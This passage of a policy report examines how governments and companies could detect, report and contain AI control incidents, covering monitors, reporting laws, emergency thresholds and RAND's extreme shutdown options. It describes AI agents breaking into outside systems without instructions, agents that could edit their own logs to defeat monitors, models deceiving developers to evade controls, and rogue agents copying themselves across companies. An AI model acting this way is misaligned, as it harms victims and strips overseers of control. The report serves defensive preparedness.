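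The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. In a demanding drill, the organisers might add a record of a fake break-in to thousands of genuine records on a Friday evening, without telling the monitoring team. They then time how long the staff take to notice it, stop the agent and contact the supposed victim. The last step is worth practising with a real outside organisation. OpenAI's warning went to an Australian inbox that nobody opened for almost 36 hours, and rehearsing only the internal steps might not have prevented that delay.

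Companies should also create a channel for outsiders to report suspected incidents to them. This would help a victim who already suspects a particular company, but it would have done little for the Philadelphia police, who had no reason to think an AI had written their tip.

The agencies also suggest using independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known non-profits, such as METR, when they could hire established cyber-security firms. An established firm would probably know more about tracing an intruder through a hospital's network. But METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to an incident that its own search had missed, so knowledge of AI models is useful too.

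**Detect.** Most companies use other AI systems to monitor their AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone, but people can't read everything. Even the transcripts that a filter flagged in Anthropic's search would have taken about 90 person-years to read. It would be more realistic for AI to read the records, for people to check a sample, and for technical limits to block the most dangerous actions whether or not a monitor detects them.

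Monitors also need testing. A company could plant 200 known violations in its records and count how many the monitor finds. If the monitor finds 190, it misses 5% of violations of that type, and it may miss more of the types that nobody thought to plant. An agent that can edit its own logs could defeat even a good monitor, so the logs need to be stored where the agent can't reach them.

**Respond.** The agencies list preserving evidence before shutdown, but the two can conflict. Switching off a machine may erase its memory, including signs of where the agent had been. The agencies' recommended technical controls also include infrastructure that a company uses for one task and then discards. This protects well against an agent that hides something for a later run, but the evidence is lost with the machine. The simplest solution is to copy the records elsewhere while the agent is working, so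 the duty engineer can stop it immediately without losing them.

Companies should also have what the agencies call "shut down policies", which govern when to take a model or a test offline. Such a policy is useful mostly because it protects the person who uses it. An engineer who halts an expensive training run over a false alarm can point to a written rule.

**Recover.** After stopping an agent, a company should confirm and strengthen its containment before any agent resumes work. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once staff have told them about the risks. This makes sense for a restart, because the team running the test usually wants to finish it, and an executive can accept a delay on the company's behalf. But if the duty engineer needs an executive's permission to stop an agent by cutting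 a connection, the agent can keep acting until the executive is reached.

**Report.** The last three practices treat notifying the victim, the government and the public as separate steps, so a company can take them at different times. A victim needs to know at once, but the public can often wait until the victim has fixed the vulnerability. "Notify Government" is harder to follow when the victim is abroad. In the Medicare case, the most useful contact would have been Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator.

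NSA (2026) has promoted the practices beyond their main audience. Together with the other agencies, it "strongly encourage[s]" every organisation that uses AI to adopt them, and it considers them particularly important for defence contractors and people who protect military and intelligence networks. However, its press release describes control incidents as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, while the guidance itself includes incidents that never affect anyone outside the company. A contractor who read only the release might therefore ignore an agent that broke out of its limits but reached only another server in the same building.

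### What the agencies left for later

The guidance leaves common severity scores to future work, so each company must invent its own for now. It also leaves open how to use AI to "red-team" critical systems, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. For the moment, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using AI for this only where an agent that strays from its task could not harm such systems. The precaution is sensible, but a company that follows it can't use its best testing tool on the controls that protect a power station, while an attacker with a similar tool has no such restriction.

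NIST drew a longer list from the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. It wants to work on monitoring and evidence, information sharing, and new resources to help model developers prepare. It also wants to clarify the responsibilities of a model's developers, the companies that deploy it and the people who use it.

This last gap could cause trouble quickly. Suppose a bank rents an AI agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model, and the agent starts making unauthorised payments. The bank can see the payments, the software firm has the agent's instructions, and the model's developer has the record of what the model wrote. Any of the three might be able to stop the agent, and each could reasonably assume that another was already doing it. They need to agree on who stops the agent and who tells the customers. A contract could settle this before the bank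 switches the agent on, but a small bank may not know to ask for one.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies, says few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) is meant to connect that work with ordinary cyber-security response.

### Advice for the organisations under attack

The ten practices are for the people running the agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. That is a fair description of the document, which mostly mentions victims as people the developer should contact. Other documents address victims, but they concentrate on human attackers who use AI.

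NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (September 2026) is for people who defend networks in the armed forces, the defence industry and national security agencies. It starts with basic measures, such as listing every device on the network, requiring more than a password to log in, and installing security fixes. NSA reports that these measures held up when it checked them against attack plans generated by AI and flaws found by AI. This suggests that defenders don't need a new technology for each new kind of attacker, though it doesn't show that they can install every fix in time.

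On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that help a person carry out an attack with AI agents. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's view that these packages do not change attackers' techniques or targets but let them attack more organisations, faster. The next day, the FBI's director publicised Countershift, a six-step approach to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions. One piece of its advice, as a security executive described it to Zurier, is to decide in advance who has the authority to act and to give those people the means to do so, both of which the night operator at the fictional water utility needed.

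Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, welcomed the advice but thought it came late. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he said, the fourth should hear about it in time to act and learn what to look for, what to do first and whom to call. He also pointed out that whoever receives the warning at a small water utility may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the supply. That depends on how the particular plant works, so general advice can't cover it.

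### Which threats do the documents cover?

The table shows whether each document contains instructions for a company, a government or neither. "Government" here means officials who organise a national response. An agency protecting its own network gets much the same advice as a company, so it counts as a company.

| Threat | CISA playbook (January 2025) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | NSA guide (September 2026) | Ten practices (October 2026) | CISA alert and FBI Countershift (November and December 2026) |
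|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to attack faster or more cheaply | Both, if the target is an AI system | Neither | Company | Neither | Company |
| An AI agent takes harmful actions that nobody instructed | Neither | Neither | Neither | Company | Neither |
| Automated systems react to each other too fast for people to intervene | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| The number of incidents overwhelms institutions | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

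The scores reflect what each document is designed to do, so they understate some practical benefits. An unpatched server is vulnerable to a stray AI agent as well as to one that a criminal controls, and the NSA's advice helps against both. The Action Plan scores badly because the White House used it to commission guidance rather than provide it.

Nothing in the third row fills the gap. The October practices advise a company to restrict communication between its own agents, but two navies' defences can trigger each other without exchanging a message. As for volume, CISA recognises that attackers can now reach more organisations, and advises each one to protect itself better. That should reduce the number of successful attacks, but it doesn't settle which utilities CISA should help first if several hundred call in the same week, or which of ten thousand deepfakes an election authority should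 leave unanswered.

Only one cell contains instructions for a government, and they mainly concern what CISA does with the information that companies send it.

### Is there a federal plan for the response?

Before the October guidance came out, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, argued that the rules only cover reporting. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report certain AI incidents, but "no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold".

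The distinction between reporting and response is standard. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in all directions, mainly for learning and prevention. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after a qualifying incident. Response is a third activity, and a government can receive a prompt and accurate report without knowing what to do next.

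At least one federal plan covers some AI emergencies. If AI agents disabled utilities' pumps, officials could form a coordination group under the 2016 White House directive. They wouldn't have a playbook for the agents, but they would know who leads the investigation and who helps the utilities.

The Future Society's actual wording is narrower, and it is accurate. A developer's internal test might show that a new model can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without help. The model hasn't attacked anything, so there is no cyber incident to rate. The October practices don't clearly apply either, because the model did what the testers asked. Yet officials might want to warn power companies, ask the developer to delay the release, or find out whether a rival's model can do the same. None of the documents in the table assigns those decisions to anyone.

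The October guidance doesn't fill this gap, because it is written for companies and assigns no roles to federal agencies in a national response. The administration's new AI task force, which took up the visa applications, doesn't fill it either, because it isn't a plan.

### Should companies have to follow the practices?

One argument for voluntary guidance is that agencies can issue and update it faster than legislatures can pass laws. The October practices appeared about three months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, whereas Australia expects to legislate in 2027 in response to a breach it learnt about in September 2026. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and they can revise a guide without asking a legislature. A detailed law might still require controls that AI agents had already learnt to get around.

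Companies also hold much of the knowledge, because they have the transcripts and the engineers. They may speak more openly about their mistakes to an agency that is writing advice than to one that could fine them. In comments to Zurier, John Strand, who owns a security firm, compared the government's role to that of a weather station, which warns people about what is coming and leaves them to decide how to protect themselves.

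Voluntary guidance can be slow, though. According to Nelson's history of NIST's general incident guide, NIST revised it in 2012 and not again until 2025. Even the October practices came almost 15 months after the Action Plan called for such work. If agents' time horizon doubled every 3.6 months during that period, it grew about seventeenfold.

The main objection is that nothing obliges a company to follow the ten practices. The companies most likely to adopt them already search their records and publish what they find. A careless developer can ignore them all, and outsiders may never learn that it had an incident to report. Strand mentioned that an organisation may have to answer for what it did after a warning, which is a milder form of pressure. A court or an insurer might likewise hold a developer to account for ignoring public guidance, but only after something had gone wrong.

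How much this matters depends on who benefits from each practice. A company that limits its agents' access, tests its monitors and keeps good records protects itself as well as others, so it has reasons to do these things unprompted. Notifying victims mainly benefits the victims, while it embarrasses the company and may get it sued. The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest for notification. Notification is also easier to write into law, because a deadline doesn't go out of date as quickly as a technical control. But a duty to notify wouldn't help with incidents the company fails to detect.

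Making the advice compulsory wouldn't help small utilities and rural hospitals that lack the staff to follow it. A hospital with a handful of IT staff can't watch its network all night. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum, of the security company ColorTokens, both told Zurier that the government should help fund round-the-clock monitoring that such organisations could share, and that regional responders should support them.

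## How would a government recognise that an AI emergency has begun?

A utility that monitors its network around the clock will probably notice an attack before any national official does. But its staff will see a failed pump or an odd login rather than the AI agent behind it, and they won't know whether the same thing is happening in other cities. To recognise an emergency, a government has to combine what they see with information from people who see other parts of the event.

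### Where could a warning come from?

**Developers** usually see the most. They hold the record of what an agent did, and their tests may reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. Large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about flaws, unauthorised access to their models and worrying capabilities, but it is unclear how they use the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Developers can't see copies of an open-weight model that other people run, and they have commercial reasons to hope that a strange result is a fluke.

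Independent evaluators have less reason than developers do to play down a bad result. But RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators check only a limited part of developers' work, and that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Evaluators are therefore more likely to warn that an emergency is possible than that one has started.

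Network defenders, such as security companies and CISA, can compare events at many organisations, so they have the best chance of noticing that two failures are connected. But they may not be able to tell an AI agent with a stolen password from an employee working late.

Intelligence agencies might learn that a foreign government is planning an attack, or that a foreign laboratory has lost track of an AI agent. They are less useful for detecting domestic accidents, because there is no plot to discover.

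**Affected third parties** notice the harm but often can't identify its cause, as the Philadelphia police found with their false tip.

**Whistleblowers** may know that managers have ignored an alarm. California bars AI developers from punishing staff who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and sees an agent copying itself would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and a California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Employees also need time to decide whether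 to risk their careers, so they are more likely to expose a hidden incident than to raise the alarm within hours.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that the public learnt of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents had breached. The think tank takes this as a sign of gaps in compulsory reporting. The inference is weaker than it looks, because California keeps the reports it receives confidential, so companies may have reported some of these incidents without the public knowing. But at least one major incident fell outside California's reporting duty.

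Defenders and victims are the first to know about the harm, but developers and evaluators are best placed to identify its cause. Officials can link the harm to its cause by telling developers when the incidents happened and what was targeted, so that developers can search their records for matching activity by AI agents. This does not work if the agents run on an open-weight model, because the developer may have no record of what they did.

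### Which of RAND's gaps have narrowed?

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common framework for analysing or responding to a loss of control. Experts didn't agree on which AI capabilities could lead to one or which warning signs were most reliable. Companies' safety frameworks handled escalation inconsistently, and no clear threshold defined when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

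The vocabulary has improved the most. When RAND's report came out, experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI "incident", as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes. American agencies have since defined control incidents and near-misses, and set up channels for companies to share information about both. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near-misses are valuable because a collection of them can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. However, the definition of a control incident covers much more than emergencies, since it includes an agent that ends up on the wrong server as well as one that has taken over a factory.

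There has been less progress on warning signs. RAND lists deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help among the signs that researchers have identified. California now requires developers to report one of these, deception, before it causes harm. The duty applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Two companies with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether the increase was material.

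The gap in emergency thresholds remains because state laws set thresholds only for filing a report, a much smaller step than starting a response, and the October guidance left common severity scores for later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the sorting of incident reports among the design choices California faces in implementing its law. An official there could therefore receive an alarming report on time but have no agreed rule for what to do with it.

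### What must companies report?

The table compares California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the EU AI Act. New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, although The Future Society counts the state among the places that already require reporting. Illinois has also passed a law covering incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

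| | California | New York (from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | "Critical safety incidents": injury or death from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | The same | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
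| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
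| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU column describes the duties of companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for reporting incidents, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cyber-security breach.

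Both state laws apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. But the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer must report but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that can be fined. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million.

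The bigger weakness is how narrowly the state laws define a reportable incident. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Assembly's analysis shows that the narrowness was partly deliberate, because late changes limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The same changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify the European authorities about Hugging Face,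 although European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons with each other.

The 24-hour rule has a similar problem. It gives little early warning because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and in most categories somebody must already have been hurt. If agents disabled a city's pumps without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic losses, their developer might have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived the developer. If a resident was then injured, the developer would have 15 days to tell California unless it found that more people were in imminent danger. The pumps in the fifth city would have stopped, and the fictional attack would have ended, before that deadline.

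Two less prominent provisions may help more with warning. California requires large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These could alert officials to a dangerous capability before an incident, though at the pace METR has measured, agents' time horizon would grow by nearly 80% between summaries. New York will require each large developer to name three contacts to answer questions from government. Officials could use those contacts to reach a developer at night in an emergency.

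No federal law generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a patchwork of other duties. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cyber-security incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. These duties may not cover an alarming result in an internal test.

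### Is reporting to the White House task force compulsory?

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for developers to report incidents. Stan describes it as an early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and other problems, so it could cover events that cause no injuries, which the state laws mostly leave out.

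Developers are not legally required to report incidents to the task force, although Hoefer reports that it said they "must immediately disclose" them and warned that it would not tolerate delay. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. A November account also describes reporting as voluntary. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026) reports that the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, and that Michael was still working on the procedures with the companies. Emergent is a software company, and its article gives conflicting dates for the meeting, so its details warrant some caution.

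Companies may still feel they have little choice but to cooperate. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such a threat may persuade a large developer that sells abroad. It would probably have less effect on a small one, or on one that doubts officials would find out it hadn't cooperated.

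Encouraging companies to report failures has limits too. Hoefer notes that a candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is information a victim's lawyer would want. Federal agencies can promise not to use a report against the company, but others could still sue.

California's law offers one way to give a federal system legal force. The Office of Emergency Services may accept federal reporting standards in place of its own if they are at least about as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standards but failed to meet them would break California law. Michael's procedures would first need to qualify. The task force's charter gave it 120 days from 15 October, or until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

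### A simple threshold

A government could rate every suspected AI incident on severity, spread and whether anyone can stop it, using facts that a duty officer could establish by phone.

| Points | Severity | Spread | Ability to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm outside the operator | One organisation | The activity has stopped |
| 1 | Limited loss or disruption | 2 to 4 organisations | It continues, or nobody knows |
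| 2 | An essential service has failed | 5 to 19 organisations | An attempt to stop it has failed |
| 3 | Somebody has died | 20 or more organisations | Repeated attempts have failed |

The officer adds the points. At 5 or more, the government treats the event as an emergency and convenes its national team.

The Medicare breach would score 1. The agent read some non-public files (1 point), the confirmed breach involved one organisation (0 points), and the agent's run had ended long before anyone reported the breach (0 points). Services Australia could have handled it without a national emergency.

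In the fictional attack on utilities, the pumps stop at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. The incident scores 3 at first because an essential service has failed (2) at one organisation (0) and nobody knows whether the cause is still active (1). By breakfast the attack has affected four organisations and the score is 4. By Tuesday evening it has affected eleven, and the agents have got around a technician's attempt to shut them out, so the score is 6 (2 + 2 + 2) and officials convene. On Wednesday, after further attempts fail, the score reaches 7.

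To compare other thresholds, suppose that in a year 60 events reach 3 points, 15 reach 4, five reach 5 and two reach 7. Only the attack on the utilities is a real emergency, and each meeting of the national team occupies 30 officials for a day. These numbers are invented, but any real threshold involves the same trade-off between missing emergencies and taking up officials' time with false alarms.

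| Threshold | When officials convene for the attack | False alarms a year | Working days spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Tuesday, 2 a.m. | 59 | 1,770 |
| 4 | Tuesday, breakfast | 14 | 420 |
| 5 | Tuesday evening | 4 | 120 |
| 7 | Wednesday | 1 | 30 |
| 8 | Not at all, unless somebody dies or the attack spreads much further | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 7 delays the response by more than a day, and a threshold of 8 could leave four cities with failing utilities for a week without an official emergency. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would bring the team together before seven more utilities failed, but would take 300 extra working days a year. The earlier response would easily justify the extra staff time. The greater danger is that senior officials will start sending their deputies after a dozen false alarms.

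The government can avoid much of this trade-off by setting smaller responses for lower scores. At 3 points, one duty officer could spend two hours calling the affected organisations, looking for similar failures and asking developers to search their records. Sixty such events a year would take 120 hours. The full team would still convene at 5 points.

The rule also depends on somebody connecting the reports. If four organisations call four different agencies on Tuesday morning, each agency sees an event worth 3 points, and none sees the combined event, which would be worth 4. Officials could treat all unexplained failures of essential services within 24 hours as one event until they have evidence to separate them. This would cause more false alarms in a week like the one in November 2026, when unrelated outages came close together.

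### Can a threshold work for an event nobody has seen before?

A rule like this reflects what its designers thought an emergency would look like, so it may not fit a new kind of event. The Medicare breach scores only 1, yet it was a warning that an agent might break into a foreign government's server without instructions. The Australian review criticised officials for not considering those wider implications early, and a low score might have reassured them further.

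Waiting for harm is also dangerous if an AI system delays causing it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Agents that quietly copied themselves to twenty companies would trigger none of the injury-based categories in the state laws. Even without any harm, they would score 5 under the rule above (0 + 3 + 2) if one attempt to remove them had failed, but somebody would first have to find the copies.

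Without thresholds, officials may spend the crisis debating what it is, as players did in the European exercises. The existing cyber severity scale allows the same debate because officials have to judge whether serious consequences are "likely". Counting affected organisations leaves less to argue about, and a junior officer can cite the number to justify waking a minister at night.

A government can keep the benefit of a fixed threshold and be less likely to miss unexpected emergencies if it requires officials to convene at 5 points but lets them convene at any lower score when something about the event worries them. It could also require staff to tell the national coordinator about any action an agent apparently took without instructions, whatever the score. That rule would have helped in the Medicare case.

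## What could responders do to stop or contain an AI-driven attack?

To stop an AI agent, somebody has to close the account it uses, shut down the computers it runs on, block its traffic or disconnect the system it is attacking. Most of the people who can do these things work for companies or local utilities, so even in a declared emergency, much of a national team's work would be finding the right people and persuading them to act.

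### Who can do what

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared and knows which account, machine or system to act on.

| Who acts | Measure | Speed | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Suspend accounts | Minutes | Some honest customers lose access by mistake | The attacker uses another company's model |
| Developers | Withdraw or restrict a model | Hours | Every customer loses it, including defenders | Other people hold copies of the model |
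| Cloud and network operators | Shut down servers or block traffic | Minutes to hours | Other customers may lose service | The agents run on machines that nobody has identified, or in a country that won't help |
| Infrastructure owners | Isolate control systems and run them by hand | Minutes to hours | Slower service and many more staff | Nobody has practised, or the plant can't run by hand |
| Governments | Order companies to act and coordinate them | Hours to days | Disruption and legal disputes | The company is abroad or can't comply |
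| Governments | Impose sanctions or strike back | Days to months | Retaliation | Nobody knows who is responsible, or nobody is directing the agents |

Developers can respond most precisely, because they can close one account without affecting other users. Anthropic does this routinely, and its *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on malicious operations that its staff found and disrupted over eight months. A developer that can't tell which users are dangerous may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

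On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reason was a jailbreak that let people use the models to scan software for flaws. *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world to be sure of complying. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier and called the order disproportionate. Anthropic also argued that the weakness was minor and that its competitor's GPT-5.5 shared it. The case suggests that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within about a day. But the order was a blunt measure that also cut off any defenders who relied on the models, and if Anthropic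 was right about GPT-5.5, an attacker could have switched to that model.

Developers can also withhold a model or restrict access to it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. Google gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but it wouldn't have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was running that agent internally.

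Infrastructure owners can protect a service without knowing anything about the attacker if they have a fallback. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by the retired US Army officer George Franco, suggests that a key lapse in the Colonial Pipeline attack may have been inadequate plans for shutting down and restarting by hand. Franco recommends the military practice, known as PACE, of preparing primary, alternate, contingency and emergency systems. At the fictional water utility, the primary system would be the usual control network. The alternate could be a smaller network with no outside connection, the contingency staff with radios at each pumping station, and the emergency system tankers. The first two might share a flaw because both are computer networks, so the utility should check most carefully that the contingency works.

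Governments can order companies to act where the law allows it, and can share a fix that works at one utility with all the others. Sanctions take effect too late to protect a water supply. Striking back at the attacking computers is faster, but if the AI agents run on hijacked office machines, the government would be damaging equipment that belongs to other victims.

### RAND's three last resorts

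*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme measures for a far worse emergency. Vermeer assumes that an uncontrolled AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. He chose measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, though he considers them likely to be critical parts of any wider strategy. His pessimism about the extreme measures therefore doesn't extend to the local ones.

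He thinks the option most likely to work is sending other AI systems after the uncontrolled one, although nobody has yet shown that such tools would work. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the uncontrolled AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the uncontrolled AI and delete it. The hunter would have an advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the uncontrolled AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But a hunter under tight human control might be too constrained to succeed, and one with more freedom could become a second uncontrolled AI with access to a government's data centres. Digital vermin could also slow down the computers of any hospital or bank they reached, and staff there would probably see this as another attack.

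Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. It would also disrupt payments, traffic control, emergency services and many industrial plants. Nor does the internet have a main switch. Vermeer considers three substitutes:

- The large backbone companies could stop directing traffic. Most of them are probably based outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once.
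- Officials could disable the top-level servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks more manageable, because nine of the 12 organisations that run those servers have their headquarters in US territory and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, Vermeer doubts that the loss would hinder a capable AI very much.
- Workers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 such exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, so a complete disconnection is out of reach.

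Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from machines in many countries and organise that work without the internet.

The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length between them. Nobody can predict how much equipment they would destroy. A windowless, metal-clad building weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection, but the long cables of a power grid are especially exposed. A government could therefore black out its own cities and hospitals while much of the AI's hardware survived. The explosions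 would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might respond as if it were one.

Vermeer suggests layering the three, with hunter AI first, an internet shutdown to stop the uncontrolled AI from spreading again, and the pulse only if everything else has failed. But the layers interfere with each other. A hunter AI can't reach infected machines through a network that officials have switched off, and its own data centres might not work after a pulse. Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't defeat a global rogue AI, that countries should coordinate their plans before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had similar doubts about a much less ambitious shutdown.

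### Matching the response to the incident

Responders have many options between closing an account and detonating a nuclear weapon. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for choosing among them. Ross Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two works aren't fully independent.

His framework covers only catastrophic losses of control. He first separates cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from cases in which they never could. A response plan is useless if control can't be regained, so he wants governments to use security engineering to keep recovery possible. For example, designers could build robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their permission, and power stations that people can always shut down by hand.

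In recoverable cases, the response depends on whether the AI is working against people. An accidental loss of control might come from many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. An adversarial AI adapts to what responders do, so officials need a series of increasingly severe measures, which he sorts into three classes. Officials should keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

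| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction on infrastructure | Automatic cut-offs within one organisation, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdown of AI systems across a sector, division of national networks | Closure of data centres and networks, with help from other countries |
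| 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdown in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

Circuit-breakers are the most practical idea here, because governments and companies could install them now without settling any argument about hostile AI. They are also the only measure in the framework that suits the two rival navies' automated defences. But automatic disconnection can spread a power failure, so whoever sets the breakers has to consider how a trip would affect neighbouring plants.

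After containing an adversarial AI, responders should remove it before they lift any restrictions, or it may resume the attack. Officials in the fictional attack stood down without confirming that the AI had been removed, shortly before the pumps stopped in a fifth city.

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should use a class of measures once the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage those measures would cause. Read literally, this rule makes them wait too long, because a shutdown can't undo harm that has already happened. It would be better to compare the cost of the shutdown with the future harm it could prevent. Suppose closing a group of data centres would cost $1 billion, and AI agents will do another $2 billion of damage if nobody stops them. If the closure has a probability *p* of working, the expected saving in billions of dollars is 2*p* − 1. Officials should order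 it if they think it has a better than even chance of working, even if the damage so far is only $50 million. If they don't know where most of the agents are running, *p* may be far below one half, and the closure would probably add to the losses.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are blurred and that he doesn't cover detection, verification or international coordination. He also doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an attack, although his choice of measures depends on it and nobody in the fictional case knows which it is for days. Agents directed by a state aren't out of control by his definition, so the framework doesn't strictly apply to them, but responders would use many of the same measures.

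### When the developer has no off switch

The developer can use neither measure against an open-weight model, as players in the European exercises discovered when criminals could run their own copies. The model's safeguards may also be weak from the start. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks in an evaluation.

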